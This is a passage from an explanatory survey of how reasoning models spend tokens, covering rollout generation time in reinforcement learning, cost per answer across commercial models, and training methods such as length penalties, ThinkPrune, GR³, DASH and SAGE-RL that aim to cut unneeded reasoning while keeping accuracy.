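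Generation takes up a larger share of training time when the token limit is higher. In *History Rhymes* (2025), it took 91% of the time for a mathematics model and 84% for a programming model at a limit of 16,000 tokens, and more than 95% at 32,000 or above. The first GPU to finish its rollouts then sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase. All these papers propose ways to speed up generation, so their examples may come from runs where it was especially slow. The figures also don't show how much of the waiting was due to overthinking, since some of the longest rollouts were probably attempts at the hardest problems.

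### Ways to shorten the wait

One remedy is the partial rollout, which *APRIL* (2025) uses. The software starts more rollouts than it needs, stops generating once enough have finished, and saves the unfinished ones to continue in later steps. If the batch above needed only 15 finished rollouts, it could end after 4,000 tokens. The long rollout would then take eight steps, with the model changing after each one, so its text would come from eight slightly different versions of the model.

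Asynchronous training goes further by having some GPUs generate rollouts continuously while others update the model. As *BubbleSpec* (2026) explains, neither group then has to wait long for the other. But here too the model learns partly from rollouts that an older version generated. Those rollouts are a less reliable guide to what the current model would do, and correcting for this gets harder the more the two versions differ.

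Speculative decoding avoids this problem. A method that needs little compute guesses the next several tokens, and the model checks all the guesses at once and keeps those that match what it would have written. *Beat the long tail* (2025) points out that synchronous training leaves plenty of spare capacity for this, because most slots are empty when only the last few rollouts are still running. *SRT* takes its guesses from the model's earlier rollouts for the same problem, which are often similar. *BubbleSpec* prepares its guesses on the idle GPUs.

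These methods speed up training but don't shorten the model's responses. A model that has learned to re-check its answers will do so just as often in use, however efficiently its developers trained it.

### Responses cut off at the limit

A token limit caps the wait, but it also penalises sound reasoning that runs out of tokens before giving an answer. Suppose four rollouts score 1, 1, 0 and 0, and one of the zeros is a good solution that ran out of tokens. That rollout gets an advantage of −1, the same as the real failure, and the update makes its sound steps less likely.

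*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, tested two remedies while training Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics. The first, overlong filtering, leaves responses cut off at the length limit out of the update. This made training much steadier and raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 30% to 36%. The second is a gradual penalty for responses that approach the limit. The researchers added the changes one after another.

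| Training method | Accuracy, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + Leave out cut-off responses | 36% |
| + Let probabilities rise further in one update | 38% |
| + Penalise responses gradually near the limit | 41% |
| + Weight all tokens in the batch equally | 42% |
| + Use only problems with both right and wrong rollouts | 50% |

The gradual penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to 1 point at the limit of 20,480. A right answer earns 1 before the penalty and a wrong one earns −1. A right answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the penalty range, therefore scores 0.5, and one of 20,480 tokens scores 0. This lowers the reward gradually as answers approach the limit, instead of all at once. Each gain in the table was measured with the changes above it already in place, so the 3-point gain from the gradual penalty might have been larger or smaller if the changes had been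 added in a different order.

The last change requires extra rollouts, because the program discards and replaces problems that the model always solves or always fails. The researchers note that this doesn't necessarily slow training, since the longest rollouts already determine most of the generation time.

Filtering removes the length limit's indirect penalty on very long responses. *VL Norm* (2025) tested both of DAPO's remedies on the number game Countdown with a 3-billion-parameter model. Neither helped, and filtering produced the longest responses of all the methods compared.

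*EasyPPO* (2026) found worse effects with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, an 8,192-token limit, and PPO instead of GRPO. When the researchers excluded cut-off responses from the training of both the language model and its value model, more and more responses hit the limit and scores fell. When they excluded them only from the language model's training, training went well at first but later collapsed.

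The different token limits may explain part of this disagreement. At 20,480 tokens, cut-off responses may have been rare enough that filtering them out removed mainly noise. At 8,192, many more responses would hit the limit, and filtering them out would leave little training pressure to finish within it. The studies also used different models and algorithms, so this explanation needs a direct test.

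### Price per token and cost per answer

Companies charge the same rate for reasoning tokens as for the final answer, so a user's bill depends on both the model's price per token and how much it writes. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on twelve tasks, including competition mathematics, science questions, programming and agentic work. In 32% of pairwise comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more in total.

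The first version of the paper, from March 2026, covered nine tasks, none of them agent work, and found a reversal in 21.8% of comparisons. The table shows the five models that cost the most in that version. The list price is the sum of the prices for a million input tokens and a million output tokens.

| Model | List price | Reasoning tokens, in millions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $30.00 | 24.2 | $768 |
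| GPT-5.2 | $15.75 | 34.1 | $527 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $14.00 | 91.9 | $1,169 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $3.60 | 91.6 | $290 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $3.50 | 208.7 | $643 |

Gemini 3 Flash's list price was less than a quarter of GPT-5.2's, but it cost 22% more to use because it wrote six times as many reasoning tokens. Chen and colleagues compared 28 pairs of models on each task and found that the model with the lower list price cost more in an average of 6.1 pairs. When they recalculated the bills without reasoning tokens, that average fell to 1.8. In agent work, the number of turns a model takes also affects how models rank by cost.

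The paper's largest reversal is 28-fold, but it is between Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran with its reasoning switched off. Gemini 3 Flash also cost 6.2 times as much as GPT-5.2, which did reason, on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test.

Costs also vary when one model answers the same question repeatedly. Chen and colleagues ran three models six times on each of 60 AIME problems. On average, the longest run used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest, and the largest difference was 9.7 times, for GPT-5 Mini. These differences largely average out over thousands of questions, but a user can't reliably predict the cost of a single answer.

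Open-weight models may lose some of their price advantage in the same way. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed models, and up to 10 times as many on simple knowledge questions. Some therefore cost more per question despite a lower price per token.

### How much of the bill is for overthinking

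*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost across its tests of reasoning models. This figure doesn't measure waste, because the models may have needed that reasoning to get the answers right.

In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 77.1% of problems with reasoning on, using 8,728 tokens per problem, and 53.0% with it off, using 1,943. On 100 problems, reasoning therefore used about 680,000 more tokens and produced 24 more right answers, or roughly 28,000 extra tokens for each. Many users would gladly accept that. Only the extra tokens that the model could have left out while still gaining those 24 answers count as overthinking.

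A case study by Chen and colleagues uses the AIME lottery problem on which a Qwen3 model kept confirming the answer 116. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both solved it, but GPT-5.2 wrote 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash wrote 11,749, which made Gemini 3 Flash's answer about 2.5 times as expensive. The problem doesn't require 11,000 tokens of reasoning, but Gemini 3 Flash may still have needed more than 461, since a weaker model can require more steps to reach the same answer.

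Even a modest cut in reasoning tokens would change some of the rankings. These tokens accounted for $626 of Gemini 3 Flash's $643, so writing 19% fewer of them would have lowered its cost to that of GPT-5.2. Researchers found that a much larger share was unneeded in open-weight models on mathematics, but no comparable measurement exists for Gemini 3 Flash on these tasks.

Those redundancy percentages are usually averages over traces, in which a short trace counts as much as a long one. Users pay by the token, so the percentages can't be applied directly to a bill. Suppose a model answers 90 easy questions with 1,000 tokens each, 80% of them unneeded, and 10 hard questions with 20,000 tokens each, 30% of them unneeded. Average redundancy is then 75%, but only 132,000 of the 290,000 tokens are unneeded, so overthinking accounts for 46% of the bill.

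In real workloads, a few hard questions probably account for much of the cost. In *GIM* (2026), a test that combines several kinds of thinking, token use rose roughly exponentially with question difficulty in nearly every model. Cutting the reasoning is most likely to lose right answers on these hard questions.

Outsiders can compare a closed model with itself under different reasoning settings, though they can't cut its traces at chosen points. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) did this for Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 problems from the 2026 AIME, with five attempts at each problem per setting. One comparison showed no detectable difference in accuracy. The estimated gain was 1.3 percentage points, but the data were compatible with a gain of up to 4.67, which might justify the extra reasoning. It takes many attempts to show that extra reasoning does not improve accuracy.

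### Token use in models released in late 2026

Some of the newest models use far fewer tokens than their rivals or predecessors. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task at its highest setting, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 used 78,000 and got the same overall score. In coding, GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens per task as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, and scored higher.

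There was no general decline in output tokens, though. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that the newer model used 10% to 30% more output tokens than GPT-6 Sol. It also scored higher and cost 31% less per task, so output tokens are only part of the cost when a model works as an agent. Claude Sonnet 5.5, released the same month, used more output tokens per task than any model Artificial Analysis had tested before.

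The clearest claim of a reduction in tokens comes from OpenAI, which says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the two models, released in November, give better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. *深拆 GPT-6.2 Astra*, an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone, puts the reduction for Astra at 22%.

*OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (micjm, 2026), a blog post, uses data from a system that gives two models the same real task and compares their work. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol reasoned about as much as their opponents, but the two 6.2 models reasoned much less. A drop this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.0064 for Astra and 0.00013 for Sol). However, the data come from one person and measure reasoning relative to the opponents, so the ratio would also fall if the newer models used the same number of tokens as before but faced opponents that reasoned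 at greater length.

Independent tests support this but don't settle it. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places OpenAI's models along most of the token-efficiency frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on score with the same number of tokens or fewer. A model can reach that frontier by scoring higher as well as by using fewer tokens, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra.

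OpenAI's own cost figures are stronger evidence that token use fell. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), the new Astra beat the old one on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI cut its prices by 20% for input and output, and by 60% for input the model has already processed, so the same tokens would still have cost at least 40% as much as before. The new model must therefore have used fewer tokens, though some of the saving may have been in input rather than reasoning.

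A model can save tokens by leaving out useful work, so using fewer tokens doesn't necessarily mean less overthinking. Artificial Analysis found no improvement in coding for GPT-6.2 Astra and a 3-point drop for GPT-6.2 Sol, which was more likely than its predecessor to omit key facts when answering questions about code. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that early testers complained of unproductive loops and of tasks that ended too soon. OpenAI believes some of these testers missed last-minute improvements.

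## Training methods that cut unneeded reasoning

Shorter traces are an improvement only if the model still solves the problems it solved before. Developers have tried to shorten traces without losing accuracy by changing the reward, how the update assigns credit, the rollouts the model learns from, and the model's ability to check its own work. Several methods cut a quarter or more of the tokens on mathematics problems with little or no loss of accuracy. However, many of the tests start from small distilled models that have had no reinforcement learning of their own. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes such models more accurate and often briefer, so the fairest comparison is with the same model after ordinary reinforcement learning, rather than before it.

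### Putting a price on length

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, made right answers worth less when they are long. A wrong answer earns 0, and a right one earns

reward = 1 − α × σ((length − mean) / standard deviation)

The mean and standard deviation of length come from the correct answers to the same problem, so a solution isn't penalized for being long just because the problem is hard. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If α is 0.2, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.90, one that is a standard deviation longer gets 0.85, and one that is a standard deviation shorter gets 0.95. All correct answers still get higher rewards than wrong ones.

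After 100 training steps with α at 0.1, a distilled 7-billion-parameter model wrote about 2,800 tokens per MATH problem instead of 4,000 and lost 1 percentage point of accuracy. With α at 0.2, it wrote about 9,000 tokens per 2024 AIME problem instead of 14,000 and lost 2 points. Traces also became shorter in a run with no penalty, so the penalty caused only part of these reductions. Compared with that run, an α of 0.2 cut token use by 77% on GSM8K, where the model needed less reasoning, and by 22% on AIME. An α of 0.4 shortened responses so fast that accuracy fell further.

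Arora and Zanette also found that a length penalty works badly with the standard form of GRPO. Suppose every rollout in a group is right, and the rewards spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. Their mean is 1 − α/2 and their standard deviation is α/√12. The shortest rollout then gets an advantage of

(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3 ≈ 1.73

which doesn't depend on α. Dividing by the standard deviation turns even a tiny penalty into a strong push for brevity on exactly the problems where GRPO would otherwise teach the model nothing. When the researchers tried it, accuracy dropped sharply, so they left the division out, as Dr. GRPO does.

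A token limit is a cruder way to discourage long reasoning. In *ThinkPrune*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took reasoning models that were already trained and trained them further with a limit of 4,000 tokens, then 3,000, then 2,000. Responses that were cut off before giving an answer received no reward. The table gives averages over four sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
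|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 10,355 | 3,574 | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 5,914 | 3,370 | 65.7% | 63.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 8,763 | 4,494 | 85.6% | 82.4% |

The top row shows no loss of accuracy from pruning, but DeepScaleR-1.5B, which is the same distilled model after further reinforcement learning, lost 2.5 points. The distilled model could probably still improve easily with any reinforcement learning, and these gains hid the accuracy lost to the limit. QwQ-32B, which had also had such training, fell from 78.8% to 72.5% on the 2024 AIME. The procedure allowed some loss, since the researchers picked the checkpoint with the shortest responses among those whose accuracy on earlier AIME problems was within a tenth of the original.

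The pruned models still exceeded their training limit when allowed to. R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 5,631 tokens on AIME, nearly three times its last training limit. It had learned to be briefer but kept some ability to reason longer on hard problems.

### When brevity removes useful checks

Training a model to write less can also remove checking that it needs. Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *REA-RL*, trained a distilled 7-billion-parameter model with a bonus based on how the responses to each problem ranked by length, with the shortest receiving the most. Wrong answers could receive up to half of this bonus. The model could stop reflecting completely. On one school arithmetic problem, the original model reflected eight times, while the retrained one made a mistake in its 103 tokens of reasoning and did not reflect at all.

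The method has two parts. During training, a small helper model finds where the right answer first appears in each rollout and cuts the trace there. The main model then writes a final answer, and the shortened version joins the training group. The second part is a reflection reward, which lowers the score of the fifth of responses that use words such as "wait", "but" and "check" least often. Other responses are unaffected, so the model can't keep raising its score by adding more of these words. It could still avoid the penalty by writing them without checking anything. Together, the two parts made responses 36% shorter on average, with little or no loss of accuracy. The model reflected less on easy problems and about as often as before on hard ones.

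Lee and colleagues tried a milder bonus, which gave 0.2 to the shortest correct response to each problem and proportionally less to longer correct ones. Nemotron-4B then solved 58.5% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 61.8% after plain GRPO and 60.5% before any of this training. The researchers attribute the drop to the model correcting fewer of its own wrong answers. But it scored 3.3 points higher than with plain GRPO on MinervaMath, a set of science and mathematics questions, and its average over four tests was almost the same, at 56.88% against 56.95%.

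In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) retested the early methods for 800 steps under matching conditions and found less favorable results.

| Training method | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
| Limit of 4,000 tokens | 32.5% | 3,419 | 86.5% | 1,438 |
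| Limit of 8,000 tokens | 34.8% | 6,684 | 87.6% | 2,918 |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty, α = 0.01 | 41.4% | 9,544 | 76.0% | 1,349 |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty, α = 0.2 | 41.3% | 10,412 | 60.5% | 1,265 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 |

The token limits lowered accuracy on hard problems, where the model needed more tokens, while the length penalty lowered it on the easier set, by as much as 27 points. Li and colleagues attribute the latter drop to a bias towards shallow reasoning on easy problems. The two penalty rows also suggest a more specific cause. A penalty twenty times weaker produced nearly the same length on MATH-500, as Arora and Zanette's derivation predicts for training that divides by the standard deviation. If the retest kept that division, it used their penalty in the form they had warned against. The retest also ran eight times as long as the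 original experiment.

### Penalties that protect accuracy

Li and colleagues designed their own method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), around a weakness of penalties that the program simply subtracts from the reward. If a problem is too hard for the model, all of its rollouts are wrong, and length is the only thing that distinguishes their scores. The update then teaches the model to fail quickly. In their tests, ungated penalties of this kind lowered accuracy at every strength they tried. GR³ scales the reward instead:

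reward = r / (1 + α × length / average length)

Here r is the reward for the answer, and the average is over the rollouts in the group. With α at 0.33, a correct answer gets about 0.75 if its length is average, 0.60 if it is twice as long, and 0.86 if it is half as long. A wrong answer gets 0 at any length.

For answers that are simply right or wrong, this is similar to Arora and Zanette's rule, which also penalizes only right answers for length. Two precautions probably account for more of the difference. The researchers chose α so that a right answer of average length almost never gets a negative advantage, and they dropped groups in which every rollout earned full marks, where dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates the penalty.

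The table shows the results for a distilled 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained the model separately for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

| Problems | Before training | Plain GRPO | GR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.4%, 13,213 tokens | 57.1%, 11,079 tokens | 60.1%, 7,923 tokens |
| AIME 2025 | 39.4%, 14,032 tokens | 44.7%, 12,540 tokens | 46.9%, 8,582 tokens |
| MATH-500 | 92.1%, 3,994 tokens | 92.1%, 5,006 tokens | 94.0%, 1,764 tokens |
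| LiveCodeBench | 37.7%, 11,496 tokens | 42.4%, 10,956 tokens | 41.6%, 7,504 tokens |

GR³ beat plain GRPO on mathematics with far fewer tokens, and scored less than a point lower on programming. Its scaling rule also works when the reward is a graded score rather than pass or fail. In ordinary chat, plain GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's replies because the grading model gave longer replies higher scores. With GR³, the replies stayed about as long as before and scored slightly higher.

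*Anti-Length Shift* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines easy problems, which a model always solved at the start of training. GRPO learns nothing from such problems, yet the model's responses to them grew longer during training, including on problems held back for testing. Words such as "wait" and "however" became more common on both easy and hard problems. The researchers conclude that the model learns to express doubt on hard problems, where it helps, and then does the same on easy ones. This fits the earlier argument that a model that can't distinguish the two kinds of problem will check its work on both.

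Dynamic Outlier Truncation acts only on groups in which every response is correct. It shortens any response more than three standard deviations longer than the group's average to that limit. Suppose 32 correct responses average 1,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 300, and one runs to 2,500. That response is cut to 1,900 tokens and scored again. If its answer came after the cut, it now earns 0, which gives it an advantage of about −5.6 and each of the other 31 about +0.18. No value in a group of ten or fewer can lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, so the rule never applies to the groups of eight that many developers use.

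Wu and colleagues trained a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model using truncation and a cap of 8,000 tokens. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 30.0% to 52.2%, while its responses shrank from 15,498 tokens to 5,151. When they removed truncation and kept the rest of their recipe, the model scored 51.5% with 6,879 tokens. Most of the saving therefore came from other parts of the training, probably including the cap. Truncation reduced the token count by a further quarter, although the rule applied to fewer than 0.5% of responses.

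The method is easy to overdo. Cutting at one or two standard deviations made training collapse, and cutting responses in groups that also contained wrong answers lowered accuracy to 47.8%. A 32-billion-parameter model improved from 72.4% to 73.2% with the 8,000-token cap but fell to 65.3% with a 4,000-token cap. Wu and colleagues also expect difficulty applying the method to the strongest open-weight models, whose makers have already trained them on far more data than the public has.

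### Changing where the credit goes

A length penalty treats useful and useless steps alike. Dynamic Rollout Editing, by Wei and colleagues, tries to penalise only what comes after the answer. The program finds the point in a rollout where the answer emerges, adds the words "Final Answer" and lets the model finish. If the model ends its reasoning with the right answer, the program accepts that stopping point. Otherwise, it moves forward one sentence and tries again. Once it accepts a stopping point, the model writes a new final response from the shortened trace, and the verifier checks that response again.

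Each training group holds four original rollouts and four edited copies. A successful edit scores 1, a right answer without an edit scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −1. If all four originals are right and all four edits succeed, the edits get an advantage of +1 and the originals get −1, whereas plain GRPO would have given all of them zero.

This scoring creates two problems. First, the original and the edit share an opening, so a negative advantage for the original would also penalise the reasoning that found the answer. The researchers therefore exclude the original's shared opening from the update. Second, the edit ends the trace at a point where the model was unlikely to stop, and the usual limit on probability changes would halt learning there almost at once, so they use a softer limit. Both changes mattered. When the shared opening was not excluded, the model also cut reasoning that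 came before the answer, and accuracy later fell.

| Model | Tokens, as a share of the original | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens with a length penalty instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 72.1% | 71.8% | 72.3% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.7% | 63.6% | 63.9% | 95.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 75.3% | 80.8% | 79.8% | 94.1% |

These are finished reasoning models, so the savings can't come from the easy gains that inflate test results on distilled models. As intended, most of the reduction was in text written after the answer had appeared. Although trained only on mathematics, the models also wrote less on science questions and somewhat less on programming.

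The comparison with the length penalty favors Wei and colleagues' own method. They stopped it at the first checkpoint whose traces were shorter than the original model needed to reach its answer, which guaranteed short traces, but ran the other methods for a fixed 100 steps. This difference does less to explain the accuracy results, since the edited models lost at most a point while dropping about a quarter of their reasoning.

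DASH (Drift-Aware Advantage Shaping), by Lee and colleagues, splits a trace wherever the model commits to an answer. It credits segments that lead to a right answer and penalises those that lead to a wrong one. In the invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5, the model states the correct answer, 47, three times and then changes it to 41. GRPO would normally penalise the whole trace. DASH would give some credit to the work that led to 47 and penalise the last paragraph. It would also credit the re-checks, but give less for each repeated confirmation.

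| Training method | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 67.3% | 53.3% | 61.8% | 45.4% | 56.95% |
| GRPO with DASH | 68.0% | 52.6% | 62.1% | 47.2% | 57.48% |
| Dr. GRPO | 66.7% | 53.3% | 62.2% | 50.3% | 58.13% |
| Dr. GRPO with DASH | 67.6% | 57.4% | 65.3% | 47.5% | 59.45% |

DASH beats Dr. GRPO by an average of 1.3 points, gaining 3.1 points on the 2024 AIME but losing 2.8 on the 2025 AIME. Each test has 30 problems, so each difference is worth about one problem. The paper's conclusion credits DASH with the best accuracy on the 2025 test, but Dr. GRPO scored highest in the reported results. Removing single parts of DASH also changed the average considerably. Without partial credit for traces that had reached the right answer and then lost it, accuracy fell to 54.6%, below plain GRPO. Results on other models are more encouraging,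 with gains over GRPO of 1.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and 4.1 for Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

DASH didn't save tokens. Responses were 0.03% longer than with Dr. GRPO, although the model abandoned its approach 41% less often, hedged 14% less, and more often identified a contradiction in its work. For someone paying by the token, the only benefit is the extra right answers. The traces may not have shrunk because re-checks still receive credit.

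### Changing what the model samples

A model can learn to stop earlier only if some of its rollouts stop earlier. Huang and colleagues supplied such rollouts with their search method, SAGE. In SAGE-RL, two of the eight rollouts for each problem come from the search and six from ordinary random sampling. The rest of the training is unchanged, and the reward has no length term. The search tends to return traces that are shorter and more often right, so in groups with both right and wrong answers, the positive advantages go more often to short traces.

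| Problems | Qwen3-8B before training | Plain GRPO | SAGE-RL with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 94.4%, 5,640 tokens | 93.6%, 4,470 tokens | 95.0%, 3,015 tokens |
| AIME 2024 | 73.2%, 15,920 tokens | 72.8%, 10,573 tokens | 73.5%, 8,975 tokens |
| AIME 2025 | 67.3%, 18,342 tokens | 66.6%, 13,981 tokens | 66.6%, 10,052 tokens |
| OlympiadBench | 46.6%, 11,707 tokens | 45.1%, 7,512 tokens | 45.4%, 5,972 tokens |

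Models trained with SAGE-RL used 15% to 33% fewer tokens than models trained with plain GRPO, with equal or slightly better accuracy. They more often stopped as soon as they had written the right answer, so the saving came at least partly from less re-checking. The trained models needed no search when answering questions, but the search lengthened training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by about 11%, from 27.1 to 30.2 hours.

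Plain GRPO accounts for a large part of the reduction here. It shortened Qwen3-8B's traces on the 2024 AIME by a third, but in experiments by Wei and colleagues it shortened the same model's traces on that test by less than 2%. Details such as the token limit and the choice of problems can evidently matter as much as the method being tested, so ranking methods by comparing reductions across papers is risky.

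Huang and colleagues also compared SAGE-RL with earlier methods on a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model that originally scored 83.2% on MATH-500. Training with ThinkPrune's 2,000-token limit lowered the score to 81.7%, and the model used 2,826 tokens. Arora and Zanette's penalty lowered it to 82.0%, with 2,821 tokens. SAGE-RL raised it to 84.8% with slightly more tokens, 2,915.

### Training the checker

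If weak self-verification causes repeated checking, training a model to judge its answers better may not shorten its reasoning much unless the model also learns to check fewer times. In the earlier illustration, each check passed 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and three checks gave 92% accuracy and took 4.2 paths on average. If training improves those pass rates to 95% and 5%, a single check gives 89% accuracy and takes 3.1 paths. But a model that still checks three times takes 3.9 paths, nearly as many as before.

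Two projects from 2025 trained models to check their own work. *S2R* first trained a conventional mathematics model on about 3,100 examples of self-verification and self-correction, then strengthened both skills with reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 51.0% to 81.6%. *DeepSeekMath-V2* trained one model to grade proofs and used its grades to reward a separate proof-writing model. It also rewarded the proof-writing model for judging its own proofs accurately. Using a lot of computation per problem, that model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students.

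*S2R* and *DeepSeekMath-V2* both aimed to improve accuracy. *S2R* trained a model that had rarely checked its work to do so, and *DeepSeekMath-V2* used the model's own assessment of a proof to decide whether to keep revising it. Both are good evidence that training can improve self-verification, but better checking can also lead to more revision, and neither project shows whether it shortens reasoning overall.

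DASH is a closer test of whether better checking alone shortens traces, because it started from a reasoning model that already checked its work. Models trained with DASH recovered from wrong intermediate answers more often, but their traces were as long as those of models trained with Dr. GRPO. This is slight evidence that better checking alone doesn't shorten traces, although DASH changed several things at once. A cleaner test would be to train a reasoning model to judge answers, without changing the rest of its training, and count the tokens it writes after the answer first appears.

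A second model can save tokens by judging where a reasoning model's trace should end. Deng and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model mark where the right answer first appeared in a smaller model's traces, without access to the answer key. Cutting the traces there removed 24% of the tokens and left average accuracy about the same, at 80.6% compared with 80.4% for the full traces. Cutting a fifth of every trace instead lowered accuracy to 74.5%. A system that can recognize the right answer and stop there can therefore save tokens without losing accuracy, whether or not the reasoning model can do both alone.

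### Letting the user choose

None of these methods can measure how much a particular user values an extra right answer, so many companies let users choose an effort setting, such as low, medium or high. These companies have published little about how they train models to follow the settings, but open research suggests several ways.

*Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes a method by Aggarwal and Welleck that tells the model in the prompt how many tokens to think for and rewards it for both answering correctly and meeting the target. When the target is exact, the penalty grows with the distance from it in either direction, so a model told to use 4,000 tokens loses as much by writing 3,000 as by writing 5,000. This makes the cost predictable but rewards padding on easy problems. Setting a maximum instead of an exact target avoids rewarding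 padding.

Another method is to train each effort mode with its own token limit, as Tang and colleagues did for their trillion-parameter model. Choosing a mode is difficult because users seldom know in advance how much high effort will help with their problem. In Tang and colleagues' results, it helped much more on some problems than on others.

Arora and Zanette instead trained a separate model for each value of α. Developers can choose from a range of trade-offs between reasoning length and accuracy, but no single model can adjust its reasoning length on request, and α doesn't correspond to a particular number of tokens.

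Users or developers can also force any model to stop reasoning at a set budget and answer. Hou and colleagues found that this works much better after training for brevity. On MATH-500, their pruned 1.5-billion-parameter model matched the original's accuracy with about half as many reasoning tokens. In one example with a budget of 2,000 tokens, the original used 453 to restate the problem and ran out before it found its mistake. The pruned model restated the problem in 166 tokens and got the answer right. An effort setting that only cuts a wasteful trace short is therefore likely to reduce accuracy more than one the model was trained to follow.

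### Whether shorter reasoning is harder to read

People read traces to find errors and to see why a model reached its answer, and researchers disagree about whether pressure for brevity makes that harder. Some expect the language to drift, because a length penalty penalizes words that help a human reader as much as words that help the model. Full sentences, linking words and restated definitions are easy to drop, and a model under enough pressure might end up writing in fragments or shorthand that only it can follow.

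Others point out that long traces are also hard to read. When a trace confirms the same answer a dozen times, cutting most of it would make the decisive step easier to find. Reasoning can also become unreadable without a length penalty. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, mixed languages, and its developers later added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

Hou and colleagues tested readability by measuring perplexity, or how poorly another language model predicts a text, which should rise if the reasoning shifts into shorthand. After pruning, perplexity went from 1.91 to 1.90 for R1-Distill-1.5B, from 1.95 to 2.02 for DeepScaleR-1.5B, and from 2.37 to 2.24 for QwQ-32B. In the distilled model's traces, words that express hesitation became much rarer, words related to checking became slightly rarer, and words that introduce calculations became slightly more common.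 These traces seem to be ordinary mathematical prose with fewer expressions of doubt.

The test is limited, however, because the judge was a mathematics model, which may follow terse working that would lose a human reader. Each sentence can also be predictable even when a necessary step is missing. The models were trained for a fairly short time and under only moderate pressure to be brief. The result is evidence against drift at that level of pressure, but it is little evidence of what would happen if a developer pushed for brevity through a whole training run.

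A training method's effect on how the model writes probably depends as much on what it rewards as on how strongly it pushes for shorter traces. A penalty on total length rewards the model for compressing every sentence, including those the reasoning depends on. Dynamic Rollout Editing leaves the text before the answer as the model wrote it and rewards stopping there, so it gives the model less incentive to change how it writes. SAGE-RL selects traces to which the model assigns high probability, which should also favour its usual style over a new shorthand. Neither paper's evaluation involved people reading the traces, so these effects on style remain predictions.
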